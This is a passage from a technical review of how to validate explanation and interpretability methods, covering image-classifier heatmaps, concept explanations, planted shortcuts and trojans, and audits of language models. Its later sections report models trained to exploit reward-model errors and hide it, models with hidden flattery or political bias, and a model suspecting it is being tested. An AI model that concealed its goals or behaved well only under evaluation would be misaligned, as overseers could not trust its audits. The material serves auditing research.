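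Interventions on activations have the same weakness. Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a concept's activation to zero may not fully remove the concept, may disturb other concepts, and may create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. Copying activations from another real input probably reduces this problem, but the combination can still be unusual.

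In earlier work, researchers altered a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. A safety auditor who tests only edited inputs may therefore be examining behavior that the model never shows on real ones.

One remedy is to retrain the model on edited inputs so that they are no longer outside its training distribution, but the test then describes the retrained model rather than the original. If the original classifier relied on snow and the researcher deletes the snow from all the training photos, the new classifier may learn to recognize the dog.

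### Letting a generator fill the holes

Zhu and colleagues instead fill the missing regions with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. FUD works as follows:

1. Keep the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important and replace the rest with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model turn the noise into content that fits the kept pixels.
3. During the last 5% of the steps, also push the new content away from the class that the classifier originally chose, so that the filling doesn't supply fresh evidence for it.
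4. Record the classifier's confidence in its original answer, then repeat with fewer pixels kept.

A heatmap gets a good score if confidence stays high while the supposedly unimportant pixels disappear. In the last steps, the image moves in the direction

$$\nabla\log P(x)-\nabla\log P(y\mid x)$$

and the kept pixels stay fixed. The first term makes the image more realistic according to the diffusion model. The second uses the classifier's own gradient to make the image look less like class $y$.

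Zhu and colleagues tested FUD on 1,000 photos with two networks. They used a detector of unusual inputs to tell edited photos from real ones. For ResNet-50, the detector's AUC was 0.90 on images from insertion and deletion and 0.69 on FUD's, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With FUD, the classifier's confidence also fell more steadily as the images lost pixels. On a measure of how consistently confidence fell, where 1 is perfect, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

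These results support the claim that FUD's images are less strange to the classifier. They don't show that FUD ranks heatmap methods more accurately, because Zhu and colleagues didn't compare its ranking with known answers, and confidence can fall smoothly even when a heatmap is wrong.

What the generator has learned can also affect the score. Suppose a heatmap for the snow-based classifier wrongly marks the dog. FUD keeps the dog, removes the snow and uses the generator to fill in the rest. If the generator has learned that huskies usually appear on snow, it may well put the snow back. The classifier would then stay confident, and the wrong heatmap would get a good score. Step 3 is meant to prevent this, but the generator may already have determined most of the scene by the last 5% of its steps.

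Zhu and colleagues cite SSIM as evidence of FUD's quality: its images averaged 0.75 with the original photos, compared with 0.27 for insertion and deletion. But if the generator restored every deleted pixel exactly, SSIM would be 1 and the test would have deleted nothing. Something close to this may happen in practice. With half the pixels removed according to Integrated Gradients, SSIM was 0.95, and Zhu and colleagues describe images at this level as almost indistinguishable from the originals. SSIM can stay this high because kept pixels, when they are scattered, reveal much of what was deleted around them.

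Cohen and colleagues instead use a generator, Stable Diffusion, to paint the classifier's second most likely class over the regions that the heatmap marks as most important. They then check whether the classifier switches to that class. Switches to unrelated classes don't count, which excludes many of the strange results of deletion. On the scale in the table above, their measure separated real methods from random maps by 0.49 to 0.69, depending on the network. Only blurring on ViT scored higher (0.59 against 0.57).

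However, the generator can produce a switch just by adding a new object. Cohen and colleagues stop at half of the image because the generator often does this in larger regions, but it could presumably do so in smaller ones too. Their score also uses the heatmap method's own maps to check that the painted region caused the switch, so each method's score depends partly on the maps being tested.

Cohen and colleagues support the new measure with a study in which 22 people gave 656 answers about which of two heatmaps better fitted a photo and its predicted class. People overwhelmingly preferred the heatmaps that the measure ranked higher. The researchers say this demonstrates improved faithfulness as well as plausibility, but such preferences are evidence only of plausibility.

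### Explanations that have to reproduce the output

Kumar and Ahuja study concept-based explanations without editing anything. These explanations describe a classifier's decision as a combination of a few concepts, such as wheels or windows. Each concept is a direction in the network's activation space and is usually shown to people as a set of example image regions. Each also has an importance value. If an explanation is faithful, its concepts and their importance values should be enough to approximate the model's output.

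Their measure, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), uses the simplest calculation that involves every part:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}(x)$$

For class $i$, $c_{i,k}(x)$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted output. SURF converts the outputs for all the classes into probabilities and compares them with the model's:

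$$\text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs. If the model gives "husky" 0.8 and "wolf" 0.2, and the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is (0.2 + 0.2)/2, or 0.2. The error runs from 0 to 1. A second version of SURF measures errors before the conversion to probabilities.

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. For a ResNet-50 classifier of everyday objects, some of the results were:

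| Method | Same top answer as the model | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |

The two methods not shown did worse. An explanation can therefore lead to the model's top answer almost every time and still misrepresent how confident the model is in it. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful, and that many compelling-looking explanations are unfaithful. They didn't measure how compelling the explanations looked, so the study can't show whether better-looking ones were more or less faithful.

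SURF's verdict is somewhat strict because most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, while SURF also checks what those concepts imply for every other image. Someone who only wants to know why a particular photo was classified as "husky" might accept a larger error. SURF is also limited to the last layer of a network, where the model's calculation is linear.

A low SURF error doesn't guarantee that people will understand the concepts correctly. Suppose one direction represents snow, but the example regions all show huskies standing in snow. A viewer may conclude that the concept is the dog. SURF wouldn't detect this misunderstanding, because the numbers in the formula would still be right.

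Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, try to replace the many task-specific measures with a single one, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). It tests whether distortions in a model's function line up with distortions in its explanations. It also accounts for the non-linearity of the model and the explanation method, which can make straight-line distances misleading. They applied GEF to text, image and tabular data, and to explanations including feature visualizations, text written by language models and sparse autoencoders.

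This wide coverage would be useful because most of the measures above work only for heatmaps or highlighted words. But explanations can presumably change along with the model and still be wrong. Swapping "snow" and "dog" everywhere can leave a reconstruction score unchanged, and it might not have much effect on how much the explanations change either.

### Consistency across images

Since every measure has faults, researchers need to test the measures too. A simple test is whether a measure ranks the same methods highly on different images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrows this test from psychology, where researchers check whether several raters agree about the same people. Here each image acts as a rater that puts the heatmap methods in order. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

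$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ measures how much the rankings differ from image to image, and $D_e$ how much they would differ if they were random. If $D_o$ is 30% of $D_e$, alpha is 0.7. When alpha is close to 0, the methods' rankings on past images are almost useless for predicting their ranking on the next one.

The 2019 study found considerable inconsistency in how the measures ranked methods, according to *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), which tries to improve reliability by changing how the classifier is trained. Shanklin and colleagues add that the measures in the 2019 study did not all capture the same notion of faithfulness. Correlating the measures with one another is one way to examine this, and *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) does so to identify which are redundant and which measure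 something different.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) reports more encouraging results with a set of measures based on mosaics of four photos, two from a target class and two from other classes. A heatmap for "tabby cat" should mark the tabby photos as evidence for the class and the other photos as evidence against it. One of the measures, precision, is the share of positive importance that falls on the tabby photos.

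On 10,000 mosaics of ImageNet photos, the reliability (alpha) of precision was 0.71 with ResNet50. For the methods that also mark negative evidence, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across the measures and the two networks. Reliability was highest when the classes were easy to tell apart, reaching 0.88 for cats and sports cars. But the measures usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on every measure.

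Fresz and colleagues also found that the mosaics that are difficult for one heatmap method are mostly not difficult for every other. Scores for different methods were rarely strongly correlated, except on two similar breeds of mountain dog, where several methods failed together. So a low score on a single mosaic may not mean that the image is hard to explain.

They stress that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. A measure that always ranked the methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. A heatmap that marked a single pixel in the right photo would get a perfect score on their measures. If a mosaic contained two photos of huskies on snow, a heatmap could mark the dogs or the snow and get the same score, since both are inside the right photos.

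### Telling a faithful explanation from a random one

A valid measure should score an explanation known to be faithful higher than one with random content. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Chan and colleagues compared measures by how often they do this. Cohen and colleagues' comparison of real heatmaps with random ones is a looser version of this test, because nobody knows how faithful the real heatmaps are.

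Kumar and Ahuja could construct a perfect explanation. The last layer of their classifier is linear, so they used its own weights as the concepts and importance values. They then made the explanation worse in two stages, first by randomizing the importance values and then by randomizing the concepts as well. The table shows the error in the probabilities for SURF and for two measures that came with earlier explanation methods:

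| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance values | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance values and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF behaved as it should. ICE's measure ignores the importance values, so it can't notice when they are wrong. ConceptSHAP's measure gave its best result to the completely random explanation. It trains a small neural network to turn the concepts back into activations, and this network was presumably able to extract the answer even from random concepts. (A second version of the measure, trained differently, gave almost the same poor result for all three explanations.)

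With random importance values, SURF's calculation still produced the model's top answer 97.5% of the time, so checking only top answers would have missed most of the damage.

Comparison with random explanations is an easy test, because even BLEU could score a fluent sentence above a jumble of words. To test whether a measure correctly ranks two plausible explanations, such as "snow" and "pointed ears", the researcher has to know which is right.

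### Planting the answer

*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses computer-drawn images, which make the right answer easier to establish. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 cartoonish bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Software can redraw any bird without a given part, such as its beak, and leave everything else the same. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the edited images resemble what the classifier was trained on more than images with blacked-out patches do.

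One of their tests removes each part in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the right species falls. It then computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between these drops and the importance that the explanation gives to each part:

$$\text{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

SD stands for single deletion and $N$ is the number of images. A result of 1 means the explanation always puts the parts in the right order, and unrelated rankings would give 0.5 on average.

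Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all were weak on this test. The methods tended to find the important parts but were poor at ordering them by importance. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another, so a result for one network is limited evidence about another.

The drops in score only estimate how much each part matters, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If a network can recognize a species from either its beak or its tail, removing just one may not change the score. Both parts would then appear unimportant, although the network needs at least one. Another of their tests relies on logic instead of score drops. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must use some combination of parts that is enough to identify the species, so a complete explanation should include one.

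ProtoPNet is a classifier that explains its answers by showing training patches that resemble parts of the new image. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of these matches and found that only 510 involved the same body part in both images. A match between a wing and a beak doesn't help a person much, but it could still be faithful, because the network may really treat the two as similar. Hesse and colleagues therefore count the body-part comparison as a test of coherence, which is a form of plausibility.

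FunnyBirds controls the data, but the network still decides how to use it. Researchers get closer to a known mechanism when they plant one in the model:

- Planted shortcuts are accidental patterns that researchers add to the training data on purpose, like the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. In later work from 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted visual shortcuts in image classifiers and found that explanation methods were often ineffective when the user didn't already know which shortcut to look for.
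- Trojans are hidden triggers that make a model give a particular wrong answer. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in an ImageNet classifier and tested whether people could identify the triggers from synthetic images.
- Compiled networks come from a program that a researcher writes. A tool such as Tracr translates the program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so the researcher knows what each part computes.

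Planting a shortcut doesn't ensure that the model relies on it, so researchers have to check. They could test the husky classifier on photos of huskies on snow and wolves on grass. If its answers follow the snow nearly every time, "snow" is the right explanation. If they follow the snow only 60% of the time, the classifier must also be using something else, and an explanation that mentions the dog may be partly correct.

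Researchers also use known answers to test the benchmarks themselves. In *Why your sparse autoencoder benchmark might be lying to you*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He measured how much the scores vary between training runs of the same autoencoder, whether they correlate with synthetic ground truth, and whether they distinguish early stages of training from later ones. Two of the benchmark's measures failed several of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, sounds especially relevant to finding shortcuts. Even the most reliable measure had trouble separating variants of the same kind of autoencoder.

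The invented people and the hidden motivation in the studies of activation verbalizers were planted answers too, in language models.

### Whether planted mechanisms are realistic

The main objection to these tests is that planted mechanisms may differ from the ones models learn by themselves, so a method could do well on the tests and fail on a real model. A trojan often has a single distinct trigger, whereas a classifier trained on ordinary photos may combine many weak cues. Compiled networks are even less typical, because their weights are much tidier than those of trained networks.

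Some researchers have tried to make the test cases more realistic. Hesse and colleagues tried adding real backgrounds and textured body parts, but the classifiers learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed, so the team kept the simple drawings. This suggests that leaving out backgrounds and textures does little harm, but it doesn't address mechanisms that combine many cues. Other researchers train networks in the usual way while forcing them to follow a known program, which gives more natural weights than compiling the program into a network.

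Hesse and colleagues also reply that a simple test is useful as long as methods still do poorly on it. This is a good argument for taking failures seriously. If a method can't identify the only shortcut in a small classifier, a developer has little reason to trust it with a large model that may have several. The argument is weaker when the planted case is harder than real ones. For example, a model trained to conceal a motivation may hide it better than an ordinary model would.

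Success is less informative because it applies mainly to mechanisms like the planted ones. A method that detects a model's reliance on snow behind huskies will probably detect reliance on grass behind cows, but it may miss a fault that depends on the relation between two objects or is spread across many units. Testing several kinds of planted mechanism makes success more meaningful, especially if some are subtle and some would seem odd to people. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their dataset alongside tests on natural images.

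### The comparison that is missing

Researchers could also test the borrowed scores by planting different mechanisms in a set of models, applying several explanation methods, and checking whether the methods with better FID, SSIM, CLIP or text-overlap scores identify the mechanisms more often.

None of the studies in this section reports that result for FID, SSIM or a text-overlap score. Zhu and colleagues compute SSIM but have no known answers. Hesse and colleagues have an estimate of the right answers but don't report any of the borrowed scores. Casper and colleagues come closest for CLIP. They had CLIP and people choose the trojan's trigger from the same options, and CLIP did worse. This tests how well CLIP interprets synthetic images, but it doesn't establish that a method is better at exposing trojans when its images match their intended class names more closely.

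## Designing a validation for safety decisions

A developer may use an explanation to decide whether to release a model, and a doctor may use one to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. A method that is good enough to give researchers ideas may not be good enough for either decision.

One reason is that the fault may be rare, so a method like the dog detector can miss every case and still be right almost every time. Another is that the fault may be one nobody has thought of, so good results on familiar faults may not carry over to it.

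Wrong explanations will also tend to be plausible, especially if a language model or an image generator helped produce them, so readers will have little reason to doubt them.

An average detection rate can hide a kind of fault that the method never finds. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that heatmaps could reveal a classifier's reliance on a hospital tag in X-rays but not its reliance on a blurred background. A detection rate averaged over both would depend largely on how many cases of each the researchers tested.

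Finally, developers optimize what they measure, and a good result on a training target is weak evidence that a method is faithful, as the autoencoders that started from false descriptions showed. A validation therefore needs cases that developers did not use to develop the method.

### A procedure

A validation for a safety decision could go through these steps in order:

1. State the claim that the explanations make and the decision that depends on it.
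2. Run negative controls: a randomized model, an exchanged model and a baseline that sees only the input.
3. Test the explanations' claims one at a time by intervention.
4. Test the method on models with planted faults and on models without any.
5. Use an evaluator that is independent of the method.
6. Report misses and false alarms separately, with intervals.
7. Report realism and fluency separately, as usability.

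Researchers have already used versions of steps 2 to 5, and step 1 follows from the psychologists' view that validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of a score. The full sequence is this report's synthesis, not an established protocol. The exchanged model in step 2, the intervals for both kinds of error in step 6, and the rule that realism can't make up for missed faults aren't established practice either.

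### The claim and the controls

The decision determines which errors are tolerable. A developer who will inspect every alarm by hand can accept many false alarms, but one who will release any model that raises no alarm can't accept many misses. The developer should write down the pass mark and the analysis before seeing any results, because reasonable analysts can reach different conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined claims about circuits, the groups of components thought to perform a task inside a network. It found a flip rate of 0.73 under defensible changes to the analysis. The choice of metric mattered most, but standardizing it removed only 0.14 of that rate. Repeating an analysis with other defensible choices takes few resources compared with finding the circuit.

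Replacing the model with another one is a harder test of an interpretability method than randomizing the model's weights, if both models are accurate but rely on different features. The explanations then have to reflect that difference.

The input-only baseline gives the evaluator everything except the method's output. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) show why this baseline matters in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to describe a false rule based on other facts. An evaluator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest.

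When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that reads a model's internals. When they didn't, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

$$0\le \text{Acc}(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

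Acc is the best achievable accuracy, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision about it. $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ when $D$, $V$ and $X$ are known. If a tool adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If it adds no information, accuracy cannot rise, however convincing the tool's output is.

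### Interventions and planted faults

An explanation usually contains several claims, and each needs its own test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe how the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program. The function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. One hypothesis was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. If an explanation had also listed the program's length as a cause, testing that claim would have required a separate edit.

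Interventions are harder to interpret if they produce inputs unlike the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues reduce this problem for their own language model by training it on texts with masked words, so inputs with missing words resemble what it was trained on.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is a good template for planted faults because it checks the models before testing the methods. They added a signal, such as the hospital tag, to training images of one class. After training, they added the same signal to images the classifier had assigned to other classes and measured how often it switched. They called a classifier faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

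The clean classifiers were essential. The researchers used SSIM to compare heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for a faulty classifier of dog breeds and 0.76 for a clean one, which ignored the tag. An auditor who saw only the faulty classifier's result might conclude that the method had found the fault, when it would have indicated the same fault in a classifier without one. SSIM also rewards shared blank areas, which may have narrowed the gap between the two scores, but the result doesn't support using these maps to tell faulty classifiers from clean ones.

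Checking that the fault is present matters for language models too. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released a collection of models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and the unmodified model's had to lie above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed, so a method that finds nothing in one of the other six may not have failed.

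### Who judges the explanations

The evaluator shouldn't know which models are faulty, and shouldn't be the model that produced or scored the explanations during development. It should also resemble whoever will use the method, because some evaluators can fail to use good evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. For faulty classifiers, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. Among those without the warning, the median was 3 with each of three explanation methods, which is more cautious but hardly a rejection. Only the group that had both the warning and a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2.

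*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) had a more hopeful result. It measured how much information explanations contain about whether a model is faulty, and found a significant amount even when nobody knows the signal in advance. The two results are compatible because a heatmap can contain information that a person doesn't notice. Developers should therefore validate whichever will read the heatmaps in practice, people or software.

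Automated evaluators also make poor use of evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that revealed relevant evidence in simple tests didn't help an auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model on its own. Agents used some tools too little, followed false leads from other tools, or saw the relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis.

### An example with 40 classifiers

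Suppose a developer wants to choose between two methods that produce images showing what a classifier relies on. She trains 20 classifiers with planted faults of several kinds and 20 clean ones, and verifies all 40. An evaluator who doesn't know which are which sees each method's images and either names a fault or reports none. These are invented results:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 20 | 90 |
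| Faults found, of 20 | 11 | 17 |
| False alarms, of 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 95% interval for the detection rate | 0.34 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| 95% interval for the false-alarm rate | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.05 to 0.36 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty models that the method catches and the share of clean models that it clears. For method A, that is (11/20 + 11/20)/2, or 0.55. Flipping a coin would give about 0.5, so there's little sign that A detects faults. The developer would still have chosen A if she had gone by FID, because its images are far more realistic.

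The slight overlap between the detection intervals doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Both were tested on the same 40 classifiers, so they should be compared on the classifiers where they disagree. B was right about 34 and A about 22. Even if they disagreed on as many classifiers as those totals allow, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.02. For the 20 faulty classifiers alone, the p-value could be from 0.03 to 0.15, depending on which faults each method missed. The developer should therefore publish the result for each classifier, not only the totals.

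Whether B is good enough is a separate question. Suppose she screens 1,000 classifiers, of which 40 have a fault, and the error rates stay the same:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 22 | 34 |
| Faults missed | 18 | 6 |
| False alarms | 432 | 144 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.8% | 19% |
| Share of cleared classifiers with a fault | 3.3% | 0.7% |

An alarm from method A gives almost no information, because 4% of all the classifiers were faulty to begin with. Method B is useful for deciding which classifiers to inspect first, but about four in five of its alarms are false and it misses six faulty classifiers. If those six all had the same kind of fault, B might never find that kind, so the results also need a breakdown by type of fault.

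Twenty faulty models are too few to support a claim of near-perfect detection. Even if a method found all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% would take about 60 faulty models with no misses.

Method A's FID still belongs in the report, under usability. If two methods found faults equally well, the more readable one would be the better choice. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction, assigning formal properties of interpretability to mathematical or quantitative tests and anything that depends on the user to studies with people.

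### Validation when nobody knows the answer

Planted faults don't help much when the claim is about something nobody can observe. Anthropic faced this problem when it used its activation verbalizer to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 internally suspected that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the test is a poor guide to its behavior after release.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and used a language model to grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as "aware" if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

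They couldn't check the results against the model's real beliefs, so they changed things that ought to raise or lower its suspicion:

- **Evaluations and real use.** Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% on ordinary conversations with users.
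- **Steering.** The researchers computed the difference between activations for a prompt saying that the model was being tested and for a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests, for example by turning a chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

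Cronbach and Meehl asked for this kind of evidence. It is much better than a high reconstruction score because a meaningless measure would be unlikely to move in the predicted direction under all three manipulations.

Another explanation remains possible. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it might recognize a benchmark from traces in the activation even if the target had not. Two of the manipulations cannot rule this out because they change the prompt, which would affect the verbalizer and the target in the same way. Steering changes the activations directly, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can report the idea of a test after someone has inserted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains, though they suspect that seeing only one activation at a time limits this.

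The researchers also don't claim that the measure is calibrated. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time, and counting a transcript as aware because of any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. If the grader made independent errors, wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 descriptions, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware from those errors alone. The 5% threshold came from a small control of 50 coding sessions. The method flagged 2 of them, both conversations about designing evaluations, which gives a 95% interval of 1% to 13%.

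The measure clearly missed awareness in at least one case. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, measured awareness was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Even the descriptions of tokens next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion. The measure is therefore best used to compare evaluations or conditions, as the researchers recommend, and can't establish that a model was unaware of being tested.

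### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

Anthropic tested automated auditors on a model whose hidden flaw was known because the researchers had trained it in. They first trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeded only if it discovered the common cause, that the model was exploiting known scoring errors.

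The auditors with the verbalizer succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, and Anthropic reports that auditors with only other interpretability tools succeeded no more than 3% of the time. The verbalizer's own training data didn't include the invented study, so the auditors weren't just retrieving it from there. However, the verbalizer didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that auditors found, and a verbalizer trained on a later layer didn't reveal the common cause.

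For a release decision, it matters more that at least 85% of audits failed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden motivation of this kind. If audits find such motivations 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm, one audit that finds nothing should lower her estimate only to about 8.6%. Ten audits would find the motivation about 80% of the time if their failures were independent, but they may well all fail for the same reason. The experiment also used one faulty model and no clean ones, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Anthropic calls it a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

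*AuditBench* covers far more cases. Its 56 models have 14 hidden behaviors between them, each trained in several ways. An auditor that could only chat with the models identified 35.5% of the behaviors. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a second language model to write many unfinished texts for the target to continue. One tool that altered activations to make the target more honest lowered success to 22.3%, because the target often confessed to faults it didn't have.

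Success depended heavily on the training method, averaging 51.3% across all the tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group would be far too confident in it. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior, and an audit counts as successful if any of the auditor's ten guesses is right, so the benchmark measures misses but not false alarms. Adding models without hidden behaviors would make it more useful for release decisions.

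Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested a verbalizer, an activation oracle and sparse autoencoders on unexpected behaviors that arose in ordinary use. They had a predictor use a transcript to estimate whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. None of the three tools made the predictions better than those from the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

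The researchers think that the training used to plant a behavior leaves unusual concepts in the activations, which stand out because nothing in the prompt accounts for them. Natural behaviors usually result from some feature of the prompt, and the tools rarely connected the behavior to that feature. When an edit to the prompt did change the behavior, the verbalizer's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The tools may still help with questions that researchers can't answer by editing the prompt, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. But a safety case based on planted faults alone now looks weak, and a validation should include some natural behaviors whose causes researchers have established by experiment.

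### Two proposed standards

For medical devices, Lago and colleagues propose a framework with four criteria: consistency, plausibility (agreement with experts), fidelity (their term for faithfulness) and usefulness (better or faster work by doctors). They also propose a scorecard that records the method's intended users, task, assumptions and known failures. This covers much of step 1, and the usefulness criterion keeps human performance separate from faithfulness.

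The order of the tests can make faults harder to find. A method has to pass on consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, before medical experts try it. A heatmap that correctly marks the snow would fail on plausibility, and its fidelity might never count. Lago and colleagues themselves give the example of a faulty classifier that relies on patient information in the background of a scan. A faithful explanation of it would score low on plausibility, so they advise evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which is better than testing them in sequence. They set no pass marks and leave each application to justify its own.

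Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, instead ask that claims about a model be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a neuron in a translation model produces the masculine form of "doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men. Both readings fit those data, so reproducing the result can't distinguish them. They lead to different predictions for a female doctor, and only such a case can show whether the model is biased.

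The three requirements don't include plausibility, which suits the search for surprising faults. Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three. For instance, they rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible and maps of a language model's attention as failing all three requirements. These judgments come from a position paper, not a new experiment. The standard sets no acceptable rate of misses or false alarms. A method could make falsifiable, reproducible predictions that are right 60% of the time, and a developer would still have to decide whether that is enough.

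### The objection of cost

Full validation takes a lot of work and compute. *AuditBench* compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 audits for each combination, or 11,648 in total. Training a verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B took Anthropic's researchers a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. A small team that had to do all this might reasonably decide not to validate at all.

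Randomizing a small classifier and running an input-only baseline take little extra work, however, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation of one behavior at one or two dollars. The number of steps can also depend on the stakes. A researcher looking for ideas can stop after the controls, while a developer who will release a model because an audit found nothing needs all seven steps.

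Cheap scores can save money as a first filter. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools this way, quickly checking whether a tool's output contained evidence of the known behavior before running full audits. They used only 6 of the 14 behaviors for these checks. Some tools that did well on the checks then failed to help the auditor, so passing showed only that a tool was worth testing in a full audit.

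A filter does more damage by rejecting a good method than by accepting a bad one, because nobody sees what the rejected method would have found. Requiring an FID below 50 would have eliminated method B. Realism and fluency scores are safer for catching plainly broken output, such as blank images or garbled text, with a threshold loose enough to let strange explanations through. To check the threshold, a developer can run a few of the rejected methods on the planted faults. If any of them finds faults that the accepted methods miss, the filter is too strict.
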